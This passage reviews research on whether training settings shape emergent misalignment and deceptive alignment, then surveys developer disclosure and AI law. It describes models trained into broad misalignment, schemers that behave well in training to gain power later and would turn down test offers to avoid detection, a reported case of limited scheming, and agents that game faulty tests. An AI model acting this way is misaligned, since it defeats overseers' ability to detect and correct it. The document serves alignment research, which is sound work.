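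A developer who checked only task performance would have considered these two models nearly equal, although one was much more misaligned. But equal task performance does not mean equal loss, as the grokking experiments showed. The lower learning rate may have stopped GPT-4o at a higher loss, after it had learned the task but before it became confident. In that case, the two models did not fit the training data equally well, and the experiment shows the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. The experiment tested only one reduced learning rate.

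Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints while fine-tuning 12 open models on the same code, with two seeds each. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the alignment gap was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. The first gap just missed statistical significance, so the two results differ less than a yes-or-no classification suggests.

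Across the seven runs that ended up misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant alignment gap had already learned 93 percent of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of it by step 8 of 40 with one seed and all of it with the other. Qwen3-235B had learned 97 percent by step 24 with one seed and 75 percent by step 12 with the other, so the best time to stop depended on the seed.

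As with the medical-image models, "no significant gap" is a loose standard. Stopping early also failed on a different dataset. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 39 percent of the task. No checkpoint had learned 90 percent of the task and still had normal alignment scores. This may be partly because their test includes questions about harm and human safety, and training on reckless medical advice directly affects the answers to those questions.

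None of these experiments varied the optimizer or the strength of weight decay, so they cannot show whether those settings matter.

### What a KL penalty costs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty calculated on the harmful training examples themselves, which is simpler for a company that fine-tunes models for customers. This penalty directly counteracts learning the harmful answers, whereas the one used by Soligo and colleagues applied only to other domains.

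Here are their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. In the last row, a small number of safe examples replaces the penalty.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| Penalty weight 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
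| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Penalty weight 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| No penalty, 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

As the penalty grows, the general misalignment disappears before the bad medical advice does. At a weight of 0.1, the model is mostly narrow, but it has also learned less of what it was trained to do. At 1.0, it has learned almost nothing. The penalty therefore changes how well the model fits the data as well as which solution it reaches. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

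The penalty also had costs on harmless tasks, though not on all of them:

- *Arithmetic with swapped symbols.* In these puzzles, a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With a KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 percent, the same as before training.
- *Questions in Faroese.* The penalty did no harm to this more realistic task. Accuracy was 44.6 percent with it and 41.6 percent without.
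- *School mathematics.* Reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3 to 90.7 percent, or to 87.7 percent with the penalty.

The first task requires the model to give answers that are very unlikely under the original model, and a KL penalty discourages such answers. A developer who used the penalty by default might not notice this drawback until a customer had an unusual task.

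Kaczér and colleagues compared the penalty with several other methods. One pushes the model's internal activity towards an "evil" direction during training, so that training does not need to change the parameters to produce that shift. This method greatly reduced emergent misalignment, but in the mathematics experiment it prevented the model from learning and in one version cut its accuracy to 38 percent.

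The best overall method was to mix selected ordinary, helpful answers into the training set. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers on which misaligned models had a much higher loss than the original model. Such examples penalise the broad solution but hardly affect the narrow one. Adding them at 5 percent removed most of the general misalignment without reducing the bad medical advice (see table). About 11 percent of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with less than 1 percent with a KL penalty of 0.1, but ordinary training on the medical data was no better.

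### LoRA rank and low rates of misalignment

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether the size (rank) of the LoRA adapter affects misalignment. It hypothesised that a small adapter has too few parameters to learn a new skill, so training strengthens a harmful character that the model can already imitate. If so, misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter could do little and a very large one could learn to write insecure code without changing the model's character.

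FAR.AI fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. On average, misalignment peaked at about rank 50 and then fell, as predicted. Held-out loss fell steadily as the rank increased, so the models did not fit equally well. But beyond the peak, models with lower loss were less misaligned, the opposite of the usual pattern, so a worse fit cannot explain the fall in misalignment.

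Other explanations are possible, though. Models with lower loss more often answered general questions with code, which the judge tended to mark as incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. FAR.AI also had to store the model at lower precision for ranks above 192.

The overall rate of misalignment was only about 2 percent, and most of the effect came from two questions. Some misalignment remained even at the highest ranks. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models whose parameters were all fine-tuned, so a small adapter is not necessary for it. The rank result justifies running a larger experiment but not choosing a particular rank.

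Misalignment rates of a few percent are hard to interpret because harmless training can produce them too. Kaczér and colleagues found a rate of 4.0 percent with insecure code and 1.3 percent with secure code in their smaller model. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports 5.9 percent after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on a taste for toilet humour.

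In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours. A training setting might therefore change the kind of harm a model does without changing its overall rate, and the studies above would mostly miss this.

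### How much the data explain

If the data determine most of the pattern, hyperparameters have less influence on it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested which features of the data matter. They created harmful examples for 12 combinations of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on each combination and tested it on all 12.

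Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts that shared a task with the training data than to prompts that shared its domain. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write a harmful medical summary. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling a person what to do.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language in which they controlled how similar the tasks and domains were. Each task had two valid answers, and "misaligned" just meant the second one, so the pattern does not depend on the content being harmful.

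This complicates the distinction between narrow and broad. A habit of giving bad advice on any subject is broader than a habit of giving bad medical advice but narrower than a general tendency to do harm. A model with this habit could look more broadly misaligned than it is if it were tested only on requests for advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to predict which prompts would produce harmful answers after fine-tuning. They averaged its activity over the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. Prompts closer to the average tended to receive more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training.

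That correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best result. Zhang and colleagues instead predicted scores for individual questions from the original model's activity, and their predictions explained 22 to 52 percent of the variation.

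Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice. Switching from the advice format to the code format reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. This fits the finding that misalignment spreads between similar tasks, since the test questions also ask for advice or opinions.

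Li and colleagues also dispute Soligo and colleagues' finding that models trained on different harmful datasets share nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. There may be several broad solutions, and the data help determine which one a model learns.

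Surface features of the data can also have large effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly.

The data account explains well where misalignment appears, but it does not rule out an effect of hyperparameters. A correlation across prompts within one model cannot show how harmful that model would have been with a different learning rate. Effect sizes are more informative. Kaczér and colleagues used the same learning rate and LoRA rank for all four harmful datasets, and the rate of general misalignment ranged from 4.0 percent for insecure code to 26.3 percent for bad security advice. Among Zhang and colleagues' 29 schedules, the largest exception on the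 bigger question sets was about 4 points out of 100. The measures differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a developer who wants to avoid emergent misalignment should examine the fine-tuning data before the learning-rate schedule.

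## Arguments about goals that training cannot tell apart

Asking a model a general question is enough to reveal emergent misalignment. A model that gave good answers only because doing so served some other goal would be much harder to detect. If it had the same loss throughout training as a model with the intended goal, the loss could not explain why training produced one rather than the other. Nobody has trained such a pair and compared them, so the discussion rests mostly on arguments that assume their losses would be equal.

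### Good behaviour for another reason

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this possibility deceptive alignment. Its example is a robot in a 3 × 3 grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The robot is trained for two episodes and then deployed for three, during which its parameters no longer change. If it goes to B in training, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. A robot that knows all this therefore serves its own goal best by behaving exactly like a robot with the intended goal until training ends.

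Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's goal must extend beyond the next parameter update, the model must have some idea of which behavior training rewards, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. The maze agents that ran to the corner probably met none of these conditions.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith puts the probability of getting one at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation. A limited form of scheming has already appeared in Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen (2025) notes that it rarely schemed overall, but did so to protect animal welfare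 in some contexts and harmlessness in others.

### Equal likelihoods leave the prior

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that a model has the intended goal, H₂ the hypothesis that it has a hidden one, and D its behaviour in training. Bayes' rule gives

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the first fraction on the right is 1, so neither D nor more data of the same kind can change the prior odds. The "prior" here covers everything other than fit that affects which model training produces, including the architecture, the initial parameters and the training settings.

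Weight decay is the easiest setting to describe in these terms. If L is the total of −log p over the training data, then minimising L(θ) + λ‖θ‖² finds the most probable parameters under a prior proportional to e^(−λ‖θ‖²). Suppose two solutions have the same loss and squared norms of 100 and 110. The odds in favour of the smaller one are e^(10λ), which is 2.7 to 1 for λ = 0.1 and 7.4 to 1 for λ = 0.2. A run that reaches the minimum ends at the smaller solution for both values of λ, as in the two-weight model. A procedure that sampled from the two solutions in proportion to their probability would return the smaller one 73 percent of the time for λ = 0.1 and 88 percent for λ = 0.2. So even in this idealised case, the effect of λ depends on whether training is more like minimising or more like sampling, which is also at issue in the debate over the volume hypothesis.

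### Counting goals

Carlsmith argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to perform well, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. On a strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible goals lead to scheming. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

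Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, so an astronomical number of functions fit the 992 examples and get nearly all the rest wrong, yet the network generalised. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to do otherwise. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

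In the discussion of the essay, Hubinger and others replied that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose 20 bits describe a whole network. A general rule that uses 8 of them leaves 12 free, so 4,096 settings implement it. A memorised table that uses 18 bits leaves 2 free, so 4 settings implement it. Even 500 such tables have 2,000 settings between them, fewer than half as many as the rule. Counting settings therefore suggests that networks should generalise, and it turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument, because functions that need fewer bits have more settings.

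In this form, the argument depends on how much of the network each goal takes up, so a long list of possible harmful goals proves little. The parody does not settle the matter either, because good results on held-out problems show that training favours rules over memorised tables, but a schemer would do well on those problems too. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states the general form with an exception for cases where there is a strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Researchers have found such a reason for addition by testing the networks, but they have no equivalent test for hidden goals.

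The number of possible goals is the same at every learning rate, weight decay and training length, so counting goals alone implies that these settings have no effect. Counting does suggest that schemers trained with different seeds would have different goals. Maze agents trained with different seeds split in this way between colour channels, but nobody seems to have checked whether models with hidden goals do too. The coin experiment is some evidence against treating all possible goals as equally likely. Many odd rules would have fitted the 2 percent of levels with a misplaced coin, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin.

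### Simplicity against speed

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares three kinds of model that all understand what the developers want and behave identically in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in, a corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it, and a deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, whereas a deceptive one can have whatever long-term goal is simplest. The deceptive model's advantage grows as the intended goal gets more complicated.

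Carlsmith doubts that the advantage is large. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer saves only on connecting a concept to its motivation. If a network stores a million concepts, pointing to one of them takes about 20 bits, so the schemer can save no more than that. However, if every extra bit halves the prior probability, a 20-bit saving still favors the schemer by a million to one. Hubinger considers the size of the advantage unknown, and suggests that developers might easily overcome 10 bits but would have to redesign training to overcome 10,000.

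A contrasting argument is that a training preference for faster computation counts against deceptive models. A deceptive model has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and look for chances to defect, which leaves less computation for the task. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal, and suggests increasing the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the extra reasoning might be a small part of the total computation on a complex task. They also warn that a penalty on computation could favour a substitute for the intended goal that takes less computation.

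Hubinger adds in his talk that a strong preference for speed would probably make models worse. Among translation models of different sizes, those just large enough to fit the training data had the worst test loss. But that is evidence about the number of parameters, and penalizing long reasoning would be a different intervention.

If the extra reasoning lowers the reward at all, the two models are not tied, and longer training should favour the one that doesn't need it. The simplicity argument gives a less definite prediction about weight decay, because weight decay penalises large parameters, not long descriptions. In modular addition, the general rule needed smaller parameters than memorising did. Nobody knows whether a hidden goal, together with the reasoning that connects it to good behaviour, needs smaller parameters than the intended goal, so stronger decay could favour either. These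 arguments also support no prediction about the learning rate, because they don't imply that a schemer would be a flatter or sharper solution.

### Whether the route matters

Those arguments compare finished models. They apply most directly if training has low path dependence, meaning that similar runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happens along the way. With high path dependence, early events can send similar runs to different solutions. In a talk, Hubinger cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence and the 100 copies of BERT as evidence of high path dependence, and leans slightly towards the view that it is low.

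With high path dependence, the order in which a model learns things affects which goal it ends up with. Early in training it has rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right in the coin game. If training corrects these to match the intended goal before the model learns how its training works, scheming offers no further improvement, and the model keeps the intended goal. Hubinger thinks the model is more likely to learn about its training first, because knowledge of the world improves performance so much. Once the model understands its training, extending one of its rough goals into the long term gives it a reason to use everything it knows about what the developers want. This improves performance immediately, without any need to correct the goal itself. Carlsmith asks whether SGD could make this change through small steps that each increase the reward.

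Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar race between the model learning what training rewards and the updates correcting its goal. Their argument implies that the learning rate in the middle of training could affect the outcome, though it does not show which rate is safer. Larger updates correct more after each mistake, but they may also cause the model to learn about its training sooner. An update after a failed attempt to defect could even improve the model's planning without changing its goal. Training for longer would not help once the model stopped making mistakes.

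The maze agents that kept preferences from earlier training showed mild path dependence, but they did not understand that they were in training, so we can learn little about this race from them.

### Whether a hidden goal would drift

Once a model behaves well purely as a strategy, its particular long-term goal no longer affects its behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the goal is then effectively fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure towards simplicity or speed. Carlsmith treats this drift as a serious problem for the model's strategy, an objection he credits to Katja Grace. If many goals lead to the same behaviour, the model's goal might drift among them, and behaving well would not protect the original one.

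In a stronger version of the objection, the hidden goal drifts toward goals that smaller weights can represent. Suppose the hidden goal is to make paperclips, and smaller weights could represent the goal of making staples. Weight decay should then slowly turn the first goal into the second. Dropping the hidden goal and keeping "do well in training" as the final goal might be simpler still, since the model already acts on that goal. A model that schemed for long enough would then become aligned, or reward-seeking if the rewards were flawed.

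The weak point is the claim that this would be simpler. A schemer can work out each time that it should do well in training, so its weights don't have to store that as a goal. Storing that goal might take more than storing a very simple hidden goal. And a hidden goal built from a concept the network needs anyway might add almost nothing to the weights, leaving weight decay little to remove. Mallen lists a related possibility that relies less on simplicity. If a schemer only ever pursues reward in training, its other tendencies may weaken from lack of use.

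Drift gives the clearest prediction about settings of all these arguments. AdamW multiplies a weight that receives no gradient by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, so about e^(−ηλT) of the weight remains after T steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, which are plausible values for pretraining, 5 percent remains. With the same weight decay, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, 99.9 percent remains. Drift caused by weight decay should therefore be substantial in long runs with high learning rates, negligible in short fine-tuning runs and absent when the decay is zero. The drift could be slower in practice, because a schemer needs some goal to motivate its good behaviour, and the gradient would restore the goal if decay weakened it too far.

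Hubinger guesses in a talk that pretraining alone will not produce deceptive models, and he regards later training on complicated goals as riskier. Those later stages often use much lower learning rates, at which weight decay has very little effect, so drift is less likely to remove hidden goals there.

The closest observation comes from grokking, where weight decay removes memorising circuits. Nobody seems to have done the same experiment with goals. Researchers could give a model a hidden goal, continue training at several strengths of weight decay, and check at intervals whether the goal had changed.

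### Selection by behaviour

Mallen uses the behavioural selection model to ask which tendencies lead to behaviour that causes reinforcement learning to strengthen them. In the simplest version, three kinds do this equally well: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn the maximum reward. The intended motivation is often not among them, because flawed rewards favour unintended ones. For example, a coding agent that wants to write correct programs earns less reward than one that also games faulty tests.

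To choose among the three, Mallen uses priors, including simplicity, counting and speed. Among these priors, the influence of pretraining should fade as reinforcement learning continues, but the tendency of unused motivations to weaken should not. Mallen also observes that current models often do not learn some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them during reinforcement learning. Settings that affect exploration, such as an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, might therefore change which motivations training strengthens, although Mallen does not report testing this.

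Developers add another round of selection when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the result. In Mallen's account, developers can expose a reward-seeker by credibly offering it a reward for bad behaviour, but a schemer that wants to be deployed would turn the offer down. If a developer trained models with ten combinations of hyperparameters and kept the one that did best on safety tests, the selection could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

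Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), warns that the behavioral selection model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motivations. In another account, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to generate realistic people in dialogues and stories. If most of an assistant's character comes from pretraining, the text used there may matter more than the settings used later in training.

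### Describing scheming in terms of weights

Weight decay and the learning rate act on individual parameters, whereas "scheming" describes a whole strategy, so it is reasonable to doubt that we could learn how likely scheming is from any fact about these hyperparameters. Belrose and Pope argue a version of this doubt, rejecting "goal realism", the view that a model has an inner goal that explains its behaviour, in favour of "goal reductionism", the view that goals are just a way of summarising behaviour. If they are right, the network has no separate place where training could put one goal or another, and it makes little sense to count the goals that would fit. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows how hard it can be to describe even a tiny network's overall strategy.

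One answer is to define scheming by behaviour. Let S be the set of parameter settings with which a model behaves well in training but acts against its developers in some specified situation afterwards. The probability that training produces such a model is

P(S) = Σ P(θ | data, training settings), summed over all θ in S.

Changing the weight decay or learning rate changes the probabilities of individual parameter settings, so it can change the total, even if nobody can describe S in terms of weights. "Labels birds by the background" is not a statement about weights either, and researchers can still measure how often training produces it. Belrose and Pope themselves accept that a goal cannot change without some change in behaviour in some possible situation. (To separate schemers from models that are harmful for other reasons, S would have to specify behaviour in several situations.)

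The doubt still applies to attempts to deduce the answer, because nobody can calculate this sum for a large network, and a goal that is short to state in English may not be simple in the network's parameters. Estimating the sum by experiment requires a situation in which a schemer would reveal itself. Hubinger predicted in a talk that fake opportunities to defect would expose some early deceptive models but stop working as models got better at recognising them. Experiments that vary the training settings should therefore be easier with weaker models.

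## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Outside researchers can vary a model's hyperparameters only if they can train it themselves. For the models most people use, researchers depend on what the developer publishes, and regulators depend on what the law lets them request.

### What the leading companies publish

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) listed the learning rate and batch size for all eight versions of the model, along with the Adam optimizer's settings and a weight decay of 0.1. In its report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, computation and training method, citing competition and safety.

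OpenAI has since released some models whose weights anyone can download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about a page on pretraining, which covers the data, the hardware and the number of GPU hours, but not the optimizer, learning rate or weight decay. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) lists the chips and software used in training but also omits these settings.

Anthropic's system cards are long, but few of their pages cover training. In the 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, the account of training data and process takes up less than a page. The Fable 5 account starts with the data sources, which are the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 had a similar summary that mentioned general methods, such as training on human feedback, but no optimizer or learning rate. The practice seems not to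 have changed much, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, covers this part under "The Usual Model Training Summary".

The cards are much more informative about behaviour. For example, Anthropic found that Fable 5's preferences differed somewhat from those of earlier models, and that it liked creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. The difference could come from new data, a new reward or a new training setting, and a reader cannot tell which from the card.

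In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by researchers at Stanford, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data and training computation were among the areas where companies disclosed least. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose much more than average and stay in business. IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, though, so it probably has less to lose by being open.

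### Settings in open-weight reports

Several Chinese developers publish the settings that American companies withhold. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) and *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) give these values for pretraining:

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon, with a limit on attention scores | Muon for most weights |
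| Peak learning rate | 0.00022 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| Schedule after warm-up | Constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then falling | Constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then falling | Falling from the start |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Largest batch | 63 million tokens | 67 million tokens | 64 million tokens |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens | 23 trillion tokens |

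Developers explain their hyperparameters less often than they disclose the values. The Kimi team chose Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token, and added a limit on attention scores because the scores had grown out of control in earlier runs. The GLM team rejected the learning-rate schedule that the other two used because models trained with it did worse on general benchmarks in early experiments. This justifies the choice only in terms of capability. In Watts and colleagues' small models, keeping the learning rate high until late in the run reduced later forgetting, an effect that benchmark scores from before fine-tuning would not show.

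None of the three reports explains the weight decay of 0.1. It is the usual default, and Han and colleagues got better results after fine-tuning with higher values.

Developers publish fewer settings for later stages of training, though there are exceptions. DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 gives a learning rate of 0.000003 and a KL penalty weight of 0.001 for the reinforcement learning of its first version.

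Fully open projects release enough for outsiders to repeat part of the training. The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 3 (2025). Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes records of its experiments as they run, including those that fail. Researchers have already used this kind of release to gather evidence about hyperparameters. Watts and colleagues were able to test sharpness-aware training on a billion-parameter model because they could start from a public OLMo checkpoint.

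### Loss without settings

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released the pretraining loss of their models, which they had long kept private. Pachocki published OpenAI's curve in a post, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

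OpenAI's chart shows each model's loss and date but not its training settings. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the chart and wished for a version plotted against training computation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. More computation, better data, a new optimizer or better settings could each have sped up the decline, but the chart does not show how much each contributed.

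The chart also includes models with similar losses and very different abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 also had roughly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so these pairs are not evidence about pretraining settings, but they show that a limit on pretraining loss alone would leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

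Even ties in loss are uncertain, because the loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, with a total −log p of 60, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token are then 0.60 and 0.75. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A matched comparison between companies would also need to correct for differences in tokenizers.

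### The European duty to give reasons

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation of the model and its training. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", which the publications discussed above mostly lack.

The annex also covers "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", but it is unclear whether "parameters" includes hyperparameters. A provider could reasonably conclude that it does, since nobody could explain the relevance of each of several billion learned weights, but could also reasonably conclude that it doesn't.

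The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), the documentation chapter of a voluntary code, sets out these duties as a form for companies to fill in. Signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, have the same duties under the Act.

The *Model Documentation Form* has two fields that could cover hyperparameters. One is for a general description of the training process. The other, "Decision rationale", is for describing "how and why key design choices were made in model training". The form does not define "key", so a provider can decide that weight decay does not qualify.

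| Field | What the provider enters | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Data curation | General description, about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Training process | General description, about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
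| Decision rationale | Description, about 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training computation | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities |

In the form's sample answer on the training process, a developer starts with random weights, which are "optimised using gradient-based optimization via the Adam optimizer in two steps". The first step is one pass over a large text collection, and the second is 10 passes over human preference data. The number of passes is the only training setting given a value. Neither the sample answer nor any field of the form covers the learning rate, schedule, batch size, weight decay or seed.

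The sample answer would therefore be the same whatever learning rate the developer had used. In Kamber and Parhi's experiment, the networks that worked on long sequences and the ones that failed differed only in learning rate, so a description at this level of detail would have fit both. By contrast, the provider must report the energy used in training to the AI Office in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures.

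### Who may see the answers

The public has no right to see the completed form. The Transparency Chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing parts of it. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may request items that are strictly necessary for its tasks, and must state the legal basis and purpose. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must protect trade secrets.

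Companies that build on a model do not receive the fields on the training process and its rationale. They may ask for more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the provider normally has 14 days to respond. A company that fine-tunes the model could argue that it needs to know the pretraining optimizer, since Qu and colleagues found that switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning does harm. The provider could respond by citing Zhao and colleagues' contrary results.

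The AI Office can also request information that is not on the form, so it could ask for a learning rate if it had a reason to. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market, but this preserves a setting only if somebody wrote it down.

The rules apply to few of the companies that fine-tune existing models. A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Soligo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which takes far less computation than that.

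### Open models and enforcement

Free and open-source models have a partial exemption. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that their providers need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

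A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 and 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.5. All three models are below the threshold, so developers of models like these could be exempt from documenting their training if the licence qualifies, but these three developers published their settings anyway. The Act's documentation duty applies in full to the companies that publish least, but regulators receive that documentation in confidence.

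The duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4 million repository cards, a million discussions and 73 million code changes on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and found just over 1,500 records that mention the Act. The compliance statements mostly concern who is responsible rather than how anyone complies. This is weak evidence about how the large providers are behaving, because the search ended one month after the Commission gained the power to fine, and many models on the platform are too small or too specialised for Article 53 to apply.

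### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model of this kind, they must publish a short report that covers its intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

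New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to disclose its optimizer or training settings, or to explain them.

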